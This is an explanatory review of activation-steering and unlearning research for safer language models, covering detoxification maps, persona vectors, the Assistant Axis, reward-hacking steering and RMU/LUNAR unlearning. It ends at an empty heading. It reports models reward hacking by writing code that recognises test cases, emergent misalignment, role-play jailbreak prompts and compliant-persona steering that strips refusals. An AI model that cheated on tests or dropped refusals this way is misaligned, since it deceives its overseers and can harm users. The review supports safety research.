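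Suppose a neuron takes the values 2, 6 and 10 on three toxic sentences and 1, 2 and 3 on three non-toxic ones. The averages are 6 and 2, and the toxic values spread four times as widely. The line that maps the toxic values onto the non-toxic ones has a slope of 8/32 = 0.25 and an intercept of 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0.5. Adding a fixed vector would instead shift every value by the difference in averages, −4.

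| Toxic value | After adding −4 | After Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 |

Both edits give the right average, but the fixed shift puts two of the three values outside the non-toxic range of 1 to 3. A larger shift of −7 would bring 10 down to 3 but send 2 to −5. With Linear-AcT at half strength, 10 goes to 6.5, halfway to its target of 3.

Linear-AcT doesn't test whether a text is toxic, so it edits harmless text as well. In the example, it changes a non-toxic value of 3 to 1.25, which is still in the normal range, whereas the fixed shift would change it to −1. When used to reduce toxicity, the method doesn't change values outside the range of the toxic examples, because it has no data there. This protects unusual states, but it treats extreme values oddly, since a value of 10 becomes 3 while a value of 11 stays at 11.

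Treating neurons separately can also miss a difference completely. Suppose two neurons take the values (1,3) and (3,1) on toxic sentences, and (1,1) and (3,3) on non-toxic ones. Each neuron takes the values 1 and 3 in both classes, so Linear-AcT changes nothing. Only a map that uses both neurons together could distinguish the classes.

### Does matching the spread help?

Rodríguez and colleagues had two models continue 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. They compared Linear-AcT with Mean-AcT, which follows the same steps but adds only the difference in averages. They also tested AURA, an earlier method that dampens the neurons that best distinguish toxic text. AURA is a removal method because it shrinks values toward zero without a non-toxic target.

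| Method | Gemma-2-2B: toxic | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU | Llama-3-8B: toxic | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1 | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| AURA | 2.12% | 14.18 | 53.0 | 1.90% | 9.52 | 65.5 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 14.21 | 51.6 | 1.38% | 9.56 | 64.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3 | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5 |

Matching the spread made no visible difference to toxicity. Both versions of the replacement removed more toxicity than AURA, especially in Gemma, but they lowered MMLU by 0.6 to 1.8 points, while AURA left it almost unchanged. The study doesn't show how AURA would affect MMLU at the same level of toxicity, because AURA has no strength setting to adjust.

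The spread mattered more when the researchers added a concept than when they removed one. They steered Gemma toward writing about each of seven concepts at a range of strengths. Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, as the theory predicts, and a judge model detected the concept in 87% of the sentences. Mean-AcT needed a strength of about 2.5. A predictable strength helps developers because the best strength for other methods varied with the model, layer and task. For instance, MidSteer needed more than its theoretical strength in Llama-2.

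### CHaRS: transport between clusters

Both versions treat toxic text as one population with one centre. But toxic comments include insults, threats, obscenities and attacks on identity groups, and these may lie in different regions of the hidden-state space. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) introduced CHaRS, a method that can move each region differently.

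CHaRS sorts the toxic states into clusters of nearby points and does the same for the non-toxic states. It then solves a small transport problem between the two sets of clusters. The solution, called the plan, specifies how much of each toxic cluster goes to each non-toxic one, and it favours short distances. Each toxic cluster i gets a displacement D_i, which runs from its centre to the average of the non-toxic centres that the plan assigns to it. A hidden state then moves along a mixture of these displacements:

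h' = h + α Σ w_i(h) D_i

The weights w_i(h) add up to 1 and are larger for clusters closer to h. With one cluster per class, this is ordinary translation.

The toxic states in the running example could, for instance, form two equal clusters centred at (6,4) and (6,−2), and the non-toxic states two equal clusters centred at (2,3) and (2,−1). The class averages would still be (6,1) and (2,1). The plan would pair each toxic cluster with the nearer non-toxic cluster, giving displacements of (−4,−1) and (−4,1). Applying only its own cluster's displacement would move a state at (6,4) to (2,3), the centre of a non-toxic cluster. Plain translation would move it to (2,4).

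Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT, steering layer after layer with both. A classifier rated the continuations of 1,000 prompts.

| Model | Method | Toxic | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 2.93% | 14.40 | 53.0 |
| | Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 14.62 | 51.8 |
| | CHaRS | 0.53% | 15.06 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 4.80% | 9.17 | 65.5 |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 9.32 | 64.6 |
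| | CHaRS | 1.23% | 9.85 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 3.43% | 10.13 | 74.3 |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 10.36 | 73.7 |
| | CHaRS | 1.03% | 10.61 | 73.4 |

CHaRS left 21% less toxicity than Linear-AcT in Gemma, 36% less in Llama and 43% less in Qwen. The Gemma difference amounts to about five toxic continuations instead of seven per 1,000 prompts, and the variation between runs is large enough to explain it. The other two differences are more convincing. Wikipedia perplexity was higher and MMLU scores were slightly lower with CHaRS in all three models, although Abdullaev and colleagues write that neither perplexity nor general ability suffered. The perplexity of the generated text, which a separate model scored, was about the same for both methods.

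The comparison omits the simplest alternative, a single difference-in-means vector. In the earlier study, Mean-AcT reduced toxicity as much as Linear-AcT, so we can credit the clusters only if CHaRS also outperforms that vector.

### One vector or many?

Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, made that comparison in October 2026, using Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B. The paper starts with a proof that limits what clusters can add. If p_i is the share of toxic states in cluster i, then

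Σ p_i D_i = μ_safe − μ_harm

whatever the plan. The reason is that every plan uses up the whole toxic set and fills the whole non-toxic set, so the average starting point is always μ_harm and the average destination is always μ_safe. In the two-cluster example, the displacements (−4,−1) and (−4,1) average to (−4,0). If the plan paired the clusters the other way round, the displacements would be (−4,−5) and (−4,5), which also average to (−4,0).

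A clustered map can therefore differ from a single vector only for states whose weights w_i differ from the cluster sizes p_i. The weights hardly differ from the cluster sizes with the settings in the released CHaRS code for toxicity, which computes four clusters from the averages of whole texts. These averages lie close to each other and far from any single token, so every token is almost equally far from all four centres and gets nearly the same mixture. Makarov found that the average movement differed from the difference in means by at most 2.7%.

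The generated text confirmed this. When Makarov steered one layer at strength 2, CHaRS and the single vector produced identical continuations for about half of the prompts. In a second experiment, he steered every layer with the original code and compared CHaRS with Mean-AcT. All eight comparisons fell within the margins he had set in advance, ±10% for toxicity and ±2% for perplexity. He did not test Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, where CHaRS had shown its largest advantages over Linear-AcT, so those results may still hold.

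Makarov then built a map that could behave differently, using 32 clusters of individual tokens and giving much more weight to the nearest clusters. As a control, he used the same clusters to build a map that moves every token by almost the same vector, which differs slightly from the difference in means. The table shows how much toxicity each map left relative to a single difference-in-means vector, all at strength 3.

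| Map | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|
| CHaRS with its released settings | +2% | +1% |
| 32 token clusters, different movement for each token | −39% | −61% |
| 32 token clusters, nearly the same movement for each token | −30% | −29% |

The token-level map was clearly better than the single vector at this strength. Its output was somewhat less fluent at equal strength, but at equal toxicity its median perplexity was 7% lower in Gemma and 12.5% lower in Granite. The gain also appeared with two other toxicity classifiers in Granite, but with only one of them in Gemma. These checks matter because the fitting data and the main classifier's training data came from the same collection of Jigsaw comments labelled by people for toxicity.

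The control, which applied almost the same vector to every token, also beat the difference in means, so much of the token-level map's gain may come from a better single direction. The token-level map left significantly less toxicity than the control in Granite but not in Gemma. Makarov leaves open whether the advantage comes from treating tokens differently, and does not try simpler ways of pairing the clusters.

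Strong steering also raised perplexity on harmless prompts, by 23 to 37% at strength 3, depending on the map. When the plan was blurred so that it sent each toxic cluster to nearly the average of all the non-toxic states, the token-level map produced incoherent text. One continuation was mostly "of the" and full stops, and the classifier gave it a toxicity score of 0.002.

### Steering a compressed model

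Companies often quantize a model before deploying it, storing its weights with fewer bits. This changes the hidden states slightly, so a map fitted on the original model might no longer move toxic activations onto non-toxic ones. Makarov tested two common formats, INT8 with eight bits per weight and NF4 with four.

INT8 changed the average hidden states of the fitting texts by 2 to 3%, and NF4 by 7 to 11%. When Makarov refitted the maps on the NF4 models, the difference-in-means vector changed by 11 to 13% of its length, and the CHaRS-style maps changed by about the same amount. The similarity follows from the proof, since the CHaRS-style maps move activations, on average, by close to the difference in means.

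Steering still worked after these changes. At strength 3, the token-level map removed 88 to 92% of the compressed models' toxicity and kept its advantage over the single vector. Refitting the map on the NF4 model did not reduce toxicity significantly more than reusing the original map. Reuse could still be slightly less effective, leaving extra toxicity of up to 14% of the amount that remains with the single vector. NF4 compression itself made one model, Granite, 12% more toxic without any steering.

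### A population is not a matched text

None of these methods pairs each toxic text with a benign version, mainly because the available data isn't paired. The Jigsaw collection, which both Singh and colleagues and Makarov used, consists of separate comments with toxicity labels. To create pairs, someone would have to write polite versions of thousands of insults, and many would have no content left without the abuse. Two unpaired collections are much easier to get. Abdullaev and colleagues present the use of unpaired data as an advantage of CHaRS over an earlier clustering method that needs a truthful and an untruthful answer to the same question.

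Linear-AcT pairs toxic and non-toxic activations only to fit a line for each neuron. It pairs them by rank, so a neuron's tenth-lowest toxic value goes with its tenth-lowest non-toxic value, whatever the two sentences are about. The same toxic sentence may be paired with a comment about football for one neuron and a comment about grammar for the next.

This can lose a comment's topic. Suppose that 80% of the toxic comments and 20% of the non-toxic ones are about politics, and the rest are about sport. Let one coordinate be 1 for politics and 0 for sport, so that its average is 0.8 for toxic comments and 0.2 for non-toxic ones. Translation subtracts 0.6 from this coordinate, so a toxic political comment moves from 1 to 0.4, although a polite version of the same comment would have stayed at 1. A transport that matched the two distributions perfectly would preserve topic even less well, because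 it would have to move 60% of the toxic comments from politics to sport.

Clusters could reduce this problem if each covered a single topic and the plan paired clusters on the same topic. But Makarov found that token-level clusters mostly reflect a token's role in the text. The largest contain function words and other common words, while those with the longest displacements contain profanity, slurs and garbled strings.

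An image experiment by Abdullaev and colleagues shows that steering can change a picture's content along with its style. They used CHaRS to give pictures a cyberpunk style, fitting it on prompts with and without style tags. These prompts came in natural pairs, but the method treated them as two separate populations. For the prompt "A man standing in front of a few horses on the street", stronger steering replaced the requested horses with cars, which the researchers describe as a functionally equivalent means of transport.

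The evidence on topic drift in text is thin. Makarov found that, at equal toxicity under the main classifier, the token-level map kept continuations at least as similar to their prompts as the single vector did, but this doesn't show how far either method had drifted from the unsteered model. Drift is a particular worry for harmless text that mentions minority groups. If toxic comments mention these groups more often than non-toxic ones do, a map between the two populations will push the model away from mentioning them. Makarov cites earlier evidence that detoxification can make models worse on harmless text by and about marginalised groups, but did not measure this for his maps.

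## Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis: controlling a chat model's character

Malice, flattery and a habit of inventing facts are character traits that can affect everything a chat model writes, whereas toxicity can show in a single word. Researchers represent these traits as directions too. They can subtract a direction while the model runs, add it during training so that the model doesn't acquire the trait, or use it to keep the model close to its usual character.

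### A vector for a trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the standard recipe in Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025). As Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe it, the recipe starts with five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show a trait such as malice, and the other tells it to avoid the trait. The model answers the same 20 questions under every prompt, which gives 200 answers. A second language model checks which answers fit their prompts, and the researchers average the hidden states over all the tokens of those answers. The persona vector is the difference:

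v = μ_trait − μ_opposite

The same steps work for malice ("evil" in these papers), flattery ("sycophancy") and making up facts ("hallucination"). The vector comes from answers, so it is a direction for response states. Like any difference in means, it may also include tone or vocabulary that merely accompanies the trait. A judge model measures the trait by scoring answers to new questions on a scale from 0 to 100.

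### Subtracting the vector at run time

The simplest way to use a persona vector is to subtract it from the model's activations at every token of the answer, h' = h − αv. Izawa and colleagues tested six traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting vectors to suppress traits and adding them to amplify traits. Suppressing a trait too strongly made the text less coherent, and coherence declined sooner and faster when they amplified a trait.

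MMLU scores reflected almost none of this damage. For every trait except hallucination, they fell by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths where the model could no longer write coherent text. Perplexity did not reliably track the loss of coherence either, and scores on an instruction-following test fell only after coherence had collapsed.

Izawa and colleagues attribute part of the damage to where the edit is made. In each model, they found three attention heads in a single layer that were mostly responsible for producing a persona. Editing only these heads controlled the traits with less loss of coherence than editing the whole hidden state, which also carries facts, grammar and other information the model uses.

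### Adding the vector during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can give a model a trait that nobody intended. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. A developer could subtract a persona vector from the finished model, but would then have to keep doing so in every conversation. Preventative steering does the opposite. It adds the harmful vector to the hidden states throughout fine-tuning,

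h' = h + εv

and stops adding it when training ends.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table gives trait scores after training on answers that show the trait.

| Model and training data | No defence | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, moderately malicious | 34.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, heavily malicious, ε = 1 | 91.7 | 63.3 |
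| Qwen2.5-7B, heavily malicious, ε = 2 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, heavily malicious, ε = 9 | 91.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, invented facts | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, invented facts | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, pirate speech | 95.2 | 2.5 |

The defence worked well against malice and pirate speech but barely reduced the invention of facts. It also depended on the vector's direction. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the malice in place, and a vector for flattery left 95%.

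To test whether the defence also blocked harmless learning, Grant and colleagues put all the malicious answers in capital letters. Without a defence, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals after training. At ε = 2, the share was 50.8%, and at ε = 3 or more the model hardly learned to write in capitals. So the settings that stopped nearly all the malice also stopped the model from learning a harmless feature of the same data.

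Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. In ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, preventative steering prevented emergent misalignment very effectively, and the models still wrote coherently. But it made the narrow task harder to learn, and in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers, it could stop the model from learning at all. They got their best overall results by instead mixing in ordinary training examples that an aligned model predicted much better than misaligned ones did.

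Preventative steering may still reduce competence less than subtraction does, because the finished model runs without an edit. Subtraction shifts every state in every conversation, and the later layers were never trained to process the shifted states. The main drawback of preventative steering is that the model learns less during training. Preventative steering isn't guaranteed to do better, though. The later layers train with the vector present and then have to work without it, so removing it also shifts the states they receive, and a large ε makes that shift large.

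### Why the weights do not learn the trait

The usual explanation is that the vector supplies the trait, so training doesn't have to change the weights to produce it. Suppose a model's state has a component of 2 along the vector, and the model predicts malicious training answers best when that component is 6. Normal training would change the weights until the component rises by 4. If the developer adds 4 during training, the component is already at 6, and training leaves it unchanged. If the developer adds 6, the component is at 8, and training lowers it by 2. Once the developer removes the vector, the component is 0, lower than the 2 it had before training.

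Grant and colleagues' results fit the last case better. The added vector made malicious answers easiest to predict at a strength of only 0.75. At higher strengths, prediction got worse but the defence kept improving. At ε = 2, the training signal had reversed and was lowering the component along the vector instead of raising it. After training, the model's states were further from the malicious end than the original model's. Training had changed the weights to counteract the vector, in addition to the vector removing the need for the weights to produce it.

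This explains why preventative steering can also reduce a trait that a model already has. When a model trained on heavily malicious answers was trained on more of them, its trait score ended 61 points lower with preventative steering than without it. Preventative steering is a removal method by the definitions used here, because training pushes the states away from the trait without using a safe state as the target. The value of ε determines how far they move.

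The reversed signal accounts for only part of the defence's effect. Deleting the part of the training signal along the vector weakened the defence, raising the malice score from 23.6 to 43.2, but did not eliminate it. Deleting the same part during undefended training only lowered the score from 90.0 to 89.6, so the model can evidently learn malice through other directions.

### How the Assistant Axis was found

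A developer can only use a persona vector against a trait that someone has thought of in advance. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a more general direction, one that measures how far a model has moved from its usual helpful character. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and bard, and collected 1,200 answers per role.
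2. A judge model sorted the answers by how fully the model had adopted the role. Averaging the hidden states of the answers gave a vector for each role.
3. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the role vectors differ most. Professional roles close to a normal assistant lay at one end and fantastical characters at the other. The roles lined up in almost the same way in all three models.
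4. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average state in the model's default character minus the average of the vectors for fully adopted roles.

The last step is another difference in means, and it gave a direction similar to the one from the principal component analysis. The axis seems to predate safety training. When Lu and colleagues added it to models that had only learned to predict text, the models more often described themselves as having helpful professions, such as therapist or consultant.

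Models can drift along this axis without an attack. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, Qwen stayed near its usual character. In conversations about emotional problems or the model's own consciousness, all three models drifted away from it. Models whose state was further from the Assistant end after one turn tended to give more harmful answers in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The correlation is only moderate because the axis measures distance from the usual character, not harm. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the Assistant, but models gave more harmful answers when playing the demon.

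### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the axis for a conditional edit called activation capping. With v as the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ as the threshold, the rule is

h' = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 10, a state with a component of 13 along the axis stays as it is, because min(3, 0) is 0. For a state with a component of 4, the minimum is −6, so the edit adds 6v and raises the component to 10. The rest of the state doesn't change. A state at −20 would also go to 10, so the edit discards information about how far below the threshold a state was.

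They set τ at the 25th percentile of the components in a pool of ordinary and role-playing answers, which they say is close to the Assistant's average. The threshold is therefore nearer the middle of the normal range than its edge, so the edit probably also shifts many ordinary answers slightly. The edit had to act on several layers at once to be useful, and the best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

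The safety test used 1,100 harmful requests, each with a system prompt that told the model to play a character likely to comply. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, which would still leave about a quarter to a third of the prompts working.

Lu and colleagues found no overall loss of capability on four benchmarks:

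- IFEval, 541 problems on following instructions
- MMLU-Pro, 1,400 questions on general knowledge
- GSM8K, 1,000 school mathematics problems
- EQ-Bench, 171 problems on emotional intelligence

Some settings even raised scores slightly. These benchmarks are better than MMLU alone, since two of them test more than knowledge and mathematics. But the researchers chose the best layers and threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

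They also replayed conversations with capping. In one, Llama had gradually come to encourage a simulated user who was thinking of suicide. With capping, its replies treated the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

### Whether a normal range is a safe target

Capping moves one coordinate of a state to a level the model reaches in ordinary use. It therefore counts as replacement with a generic safe target, but the state can still differ from normal in every other direction. Some run-time defences learn a whole safe region instead.

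The target is also only as safe as the model's usual character. The models Lu and colleagues tested were fairly safe by default, giving harmful answers to 0.5 to 4.5% of the same kinds of request without the role-playing prompts. But if a developer had trained a model to flatter its users by default, capping would preserve that behavior.

What counts as normal also depends on the situation. Requests for creative writing in a particular voice also moved the models away from the Assistant end. A novelist who asks for a menacing narrator wants that movement, but none of the four benchmarks tests for it.

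Language makes an even bigger difference. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. The cosine between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 for two independent runs in English. The model's default state lay above the English threshold only in English. A cap set on English would therefore change the default state in all 30 other languages, generally most in those with the least text on the web.

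These measurements show only position, not whether capping would make ordinary answers in Swahili worse. The direction transferred better than the threshold. Yoo and colleagues combined a role-playing attack with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Steering strongly toward the Assistant cut the share of clearly harmful answers from 51% to 23%, and the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. A developer might therefore be able to keep the English axis but would need to set the threshold separately for each language.

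### Always-on subtraction or conditional correction

In the running example, subtracting 4 from every state's harm component moves the harmful state from (7,3) to (3,3), but it also moves a typical benign state from (2,1) to (−2,1). Capping the harm component at 3 also moves the harmful state to (3,3) but leaves the benign one unchanged. However, the cap doesn't change a disguised harmful state at (2.5,3), because its harm component is already below 3.

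Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compared the two kinds of edit on a different behaviour, reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it gets a good score by cheating, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and the original versions of the same tasks to test its competence. Both edits in the table use the same difference-in-means vector, and each figure comes from 60 runs.

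| Edit | Cheated on impossible tasks | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Subtract 2 from every state | 3% | 72% |
| Subtract 6 | 0% | 77% |
| Subtract 8 | 0% | 70% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 73% |

Meek and colleagues argue that capping should be safer because its changes are small, affect fewer tokens and have more predictable effects. Capping did disturb the hidden states less, but the table shows no clear benefit for competence. The unedited model's score of 75% has a 90% confidence interval of 65 to 83%, so detecting a difference of a few points would require much larger tests.

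With vectors trained for the purpose, the always-on edit reduced cheating more than the cap did. On 309 written tasks outside programming, the unedited model cheated 42% of the time. The strongest always-on edit reduced this to 6% and the strongest cap to 18%. The share of broken answers rose from 4% to 11% with the always-on edit and to 8% with the cap. Each edit used its own trained vector, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cap's condition.

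Conditional correction makes most sense when the behaviour is rare and the direction detects it well. Reward hacking in these tasks partly meets these conditions, because the signal tended to jump shortly before the model cheated. If harmful and ordinary states overlap, any threshold will miss some harmful states or change many ordinary ones.

### Persona and refusal

An edit to a model's character can also change whether it refuses harmful requests. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, toward a compliant character. This removed almost all refusals in one model and about half in the other, even though the direction for the compliant character was nearly at a right angle to the refusal direction, which means that moving along one should hardly change the other.

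Removing the persona direction in certain later layers restored refusals to about their normal level, while removing a random direction did not. Zhong and Li conclude that the steered models still computed the signal to refuse but that the compliant persona stopped it from affecting the answer. In one model, more than half of the steered answers were broken text, and the model was largely safe by a widely used harm score even though it complied with about two-fifths of the requests.

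A developer who adjusts a seemingly harmless trait, such as agreeableness, therefore needs to test refusal as well. The dependence may also help explain how the Assistant Axis works. In Zhong and Li's models, the axis was nearly at a right angle to the refusal direction too. Lu and colleagues found that steering toward the Assistant made their models refuse only slightly more often. The models usually engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

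## Unlearning knowledge: a random target or a state of not knowing

A model that refuses a dangerous request, or answers it harmlessly, usually still has the requested knowledge. Unlearning tries to remove that knowledge while keeping everything else the model knows. Researchers represent the knowledge to remove with a forget set of texts or questions, and the knowledge to keep with a retain set. Ideally, unlearning would produce the same model as training without the forget set. Retraining a large model costs too much, so researchers look for a cheaper approximation.

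Unlearning methods that work on hidden states need a target state for the model to be in when someone asks about the forgotten subject. Of two well-known methods, RMU trains the model toward a random vector, while LUNAR trains it toward a generic safe target, the state the model already enters when it says it can't answer.

### RMU: a random vector as the target

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, set out to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. To measure that knowledge, they built WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, so publishing them doesn't reveal the dangerous knowledge itself. To check that the public questions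 were a good proxy, the researchers also tested a model on 122 biosecurity questions they considered too sensitive to release. The model scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning.

Their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), retrains the model with a two-part loss:

loss = |h_new − c·u|² on hazardous text + α · |h_new − h_old|² on ordinary text

The second part is a retain loss. In the first part, u is a vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training, and c is a large number that sets the target's length. To get u, the researchers draw each coordinate at random between 0 and 1 and then rescale the vector. Since all the coordinates are positive, any two vectors made this way have a cosine of about 0.75, so the target's direction is only partly random. Li and colleagues didn't choose that direction for any meaning it has in the model. They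 wanted large hidden states because their experiments suggested that later layers process them poorly.

The loss applies at one layer, and training changes only that layer and the two before it. The hazardous text came from biology papers and GitHub documents, not from the WMDP questions, so a lower score on those questions means the effect carried over from the training documents to the questions. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. The researchers did not try to make the model unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

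The table gives the 2024 results. WMDP and MMLU scores are percentages, and MT-Bench grades run up to 10.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

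RMU brought scores on hazardous knowledge close to the level of random guessing and lowered MMLU scores by one or two points. Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr, leaving its biosecurity score between 43.8 and 59.5 and cutting its MMLU score to between 40.7 and 51.2.

### The damage near the forgotten subject

Zephyr kept its scores in college biology and college computer science but lost much of its accuracy in virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects closest to what it was meant to forget. The MMLU average hides these losses, since a 28-point fall in both subjects would lower it by only one point if all 57 subjects counted equally. In image generators, too, erasing a concept mostly damaged related concepts.

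The retain loss explains much of this. Wikipedia articles contain little virology, so the loss doesn't specify which parts of virology the model should keep. Li and colleagues had collected retain texts on biology and computing for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text, because training on similar text tended to restore the forgotten material. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted users, such as virologists and security professionals.

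A single word from the forget set in an otherwise harmless question can also make an RMU-type model misbehave, according to *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025). The paper compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model during training, and proposes adding random noise as a remedy. The comparison fits RMU's loss, which trains the model to move its activations to c·u on every token of hazardous text, including common technical terms that also appear in harmless questions.

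RMU often leaves the model unable to write coherently about the subject it was made to forget. When Li and colleagues used an automated attack to get hazardous answers out of the unlearned Yi 34B, the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, while the attack succeeded on the original model within 50. Gibberish works as a safeguard, but a student with an innocent question about viruses may get it as well. MT-Bench would hardly reveal this problem because its questions are general.

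In the running example, RMU would send harmful states at (7,3) and (5,0) to the same distant point, perhaps (20,30). This erases the difference between them and gives the later layers a state they were never trained to process. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing all features alike and replaces the random vector with a structured one. LUNAR departs further from RMU by using a target that the later layers can already turn into a sentence.

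### LUNAR: moving to a state of not knowing

Current chat models often admit ignorance when someone asks about a country that doesn't exist. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*, use this ability as the destination. Their method, LUNAR, starts with a difference in means:

r = μ_ref − μ_forget

Here μ_forget is the average hidden state on the questions to forget, and μ_ref is the average on a set of reference questions that the model declines to answer. The researchers tried two reference sets, one of 200 questions about fictitious countries, laws and other things, and one of harmful requests. The target state is h + r for a question in the forget set and h for a retained question. Training minimises the distance between the model's states and these targets.

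This is the translation from the first section, with the "cannot answer" average in place of the benign one. LUNAR uses harmful requests as a destination because it edits the model's internal states for requests, and states that resemble those of harmful requests lead to a refusal. To keep the model from calling an innocent question dangerous, Shen and colleagues pick the layer whose edit produces answers most like "I don't have access to this information" and least like a refusal on grounds of harm.

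LUNAR trains a single matrix, the MLP's down-projection, which writes the MLP's result back into the residual stream. A fixed matrix applies to every input, so how can it shift only the forgotten questions? The researchers give an exact solution for the best matrix. Leaving out a small penalty that keeps the calculation stable, it simplifies to

new output = W x + (w·x) r

where x is the input to the matrix, W is the old matrix, and w is the linear detector that comes closest to giving 1 on forgotten questions and 0 on retained ones. The edit has the same form as MidSteer's, a score multiplied by a fixed shift. It also shows where LUNAR can go wrong. A retained question that scores 0.4 on the detector gets 40% of the shift, so questions that closely resemble the forgotten ones are the most likely to suffer.

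LUNAR adds the same vector r to every forgotten state, so it keeps the differences between them. If r were (−3,5), the states at (7,3) and (5,0) would move to (4,8) and (2,5), still as far apart as before. Keeping these differences may help the model mention the topic of a question while declining to answer it.

### LUNAR's results

Shen and colleagues tested LUNAR on much narrower knowledge than WMDP covers. PISTOL has 20 invented contracts between invented companies, with 20 questions on each, and TOFU has 200 invented authors, also with 20 questions each. The researchers first trained models on all of this material and then made them forget one contract or one author. They summarised the outcome in a deviation score:

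deviation = 100 · √(F² + (1 − R)²)

F is the share of words from the correct answers that appear in the model's answers to forgotten questions, and R is the same share for retained questions. A perfect score is 0. A second score, for control, measures how closely the answers to forgotten questions resemble a list of polite statements that the information isn't available. The table gives both for Llama-2 7B.

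| Method | PISTOL: deviation | PISTOL: control | TOFU: deviation | TOFU: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the forget set | 34.1 | 0.355 | 31.7 | 0.429 |
| Gradient ascent | 52.4 | 0.353 | 40.7 | 0.456 |
| NPO | 39.8 | 0.352 | 33.4 | 0.509 |
| DPO | 22.8 | 0.524 | 15.2 | 0.515 |
| RMU | 58.6 | 0.351 | 64.8 | 0.429 |
| LUNAR | 7.8 | 0.677 | 14.9 | 0.608 |

Gradient ascent makes the correct answers less likely. NPO does the same more gently, and DPO trains the model to prefer variations of "I don't know". LUNAR had the lowest deviation on both tests, and did so too in the two other models compared this way, Gemma 7B and Qwen2 7B.

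The sample answers show the difference in coherence. The models were asked for the effective date of a contract they had been trained to forget. The RMU model produced a number followed by repeated quotation marks and fragments, and the gradient-ascent model gave a made-up date. The LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date, and it named both companies correctly.

LUNAR also worked on facts that models had learned in their original training. In five models, the models' answers no longer contained any words from the answers to be forgotten, whichever reference set supplied the target. The score on retained facts was at least 0.976 in four models and 0.859 in Gemma. Shen and colleagues report that the models also kept their general abilities.

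The scoring favours LUNAR, however. A model that never saw the forget set is the ideal result of unlearning, yet it scored 34.1 on PISTOL, far worse than LUNAR, because its guesses share more words with the truth than a refusal does. The control score also rewards the kind of sentences LUNAR is designed to produce. DPO, which has a similar aim but trains on outputs, nearly matched LUNAR's deviation on TOFU in this model. Using "I don't know" as the substitute may therefore explain part of LUNAR's advantage over RMU, though DPO did far worse than LUNAR on TOFU in Qwen2.

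### The TULIP comparison

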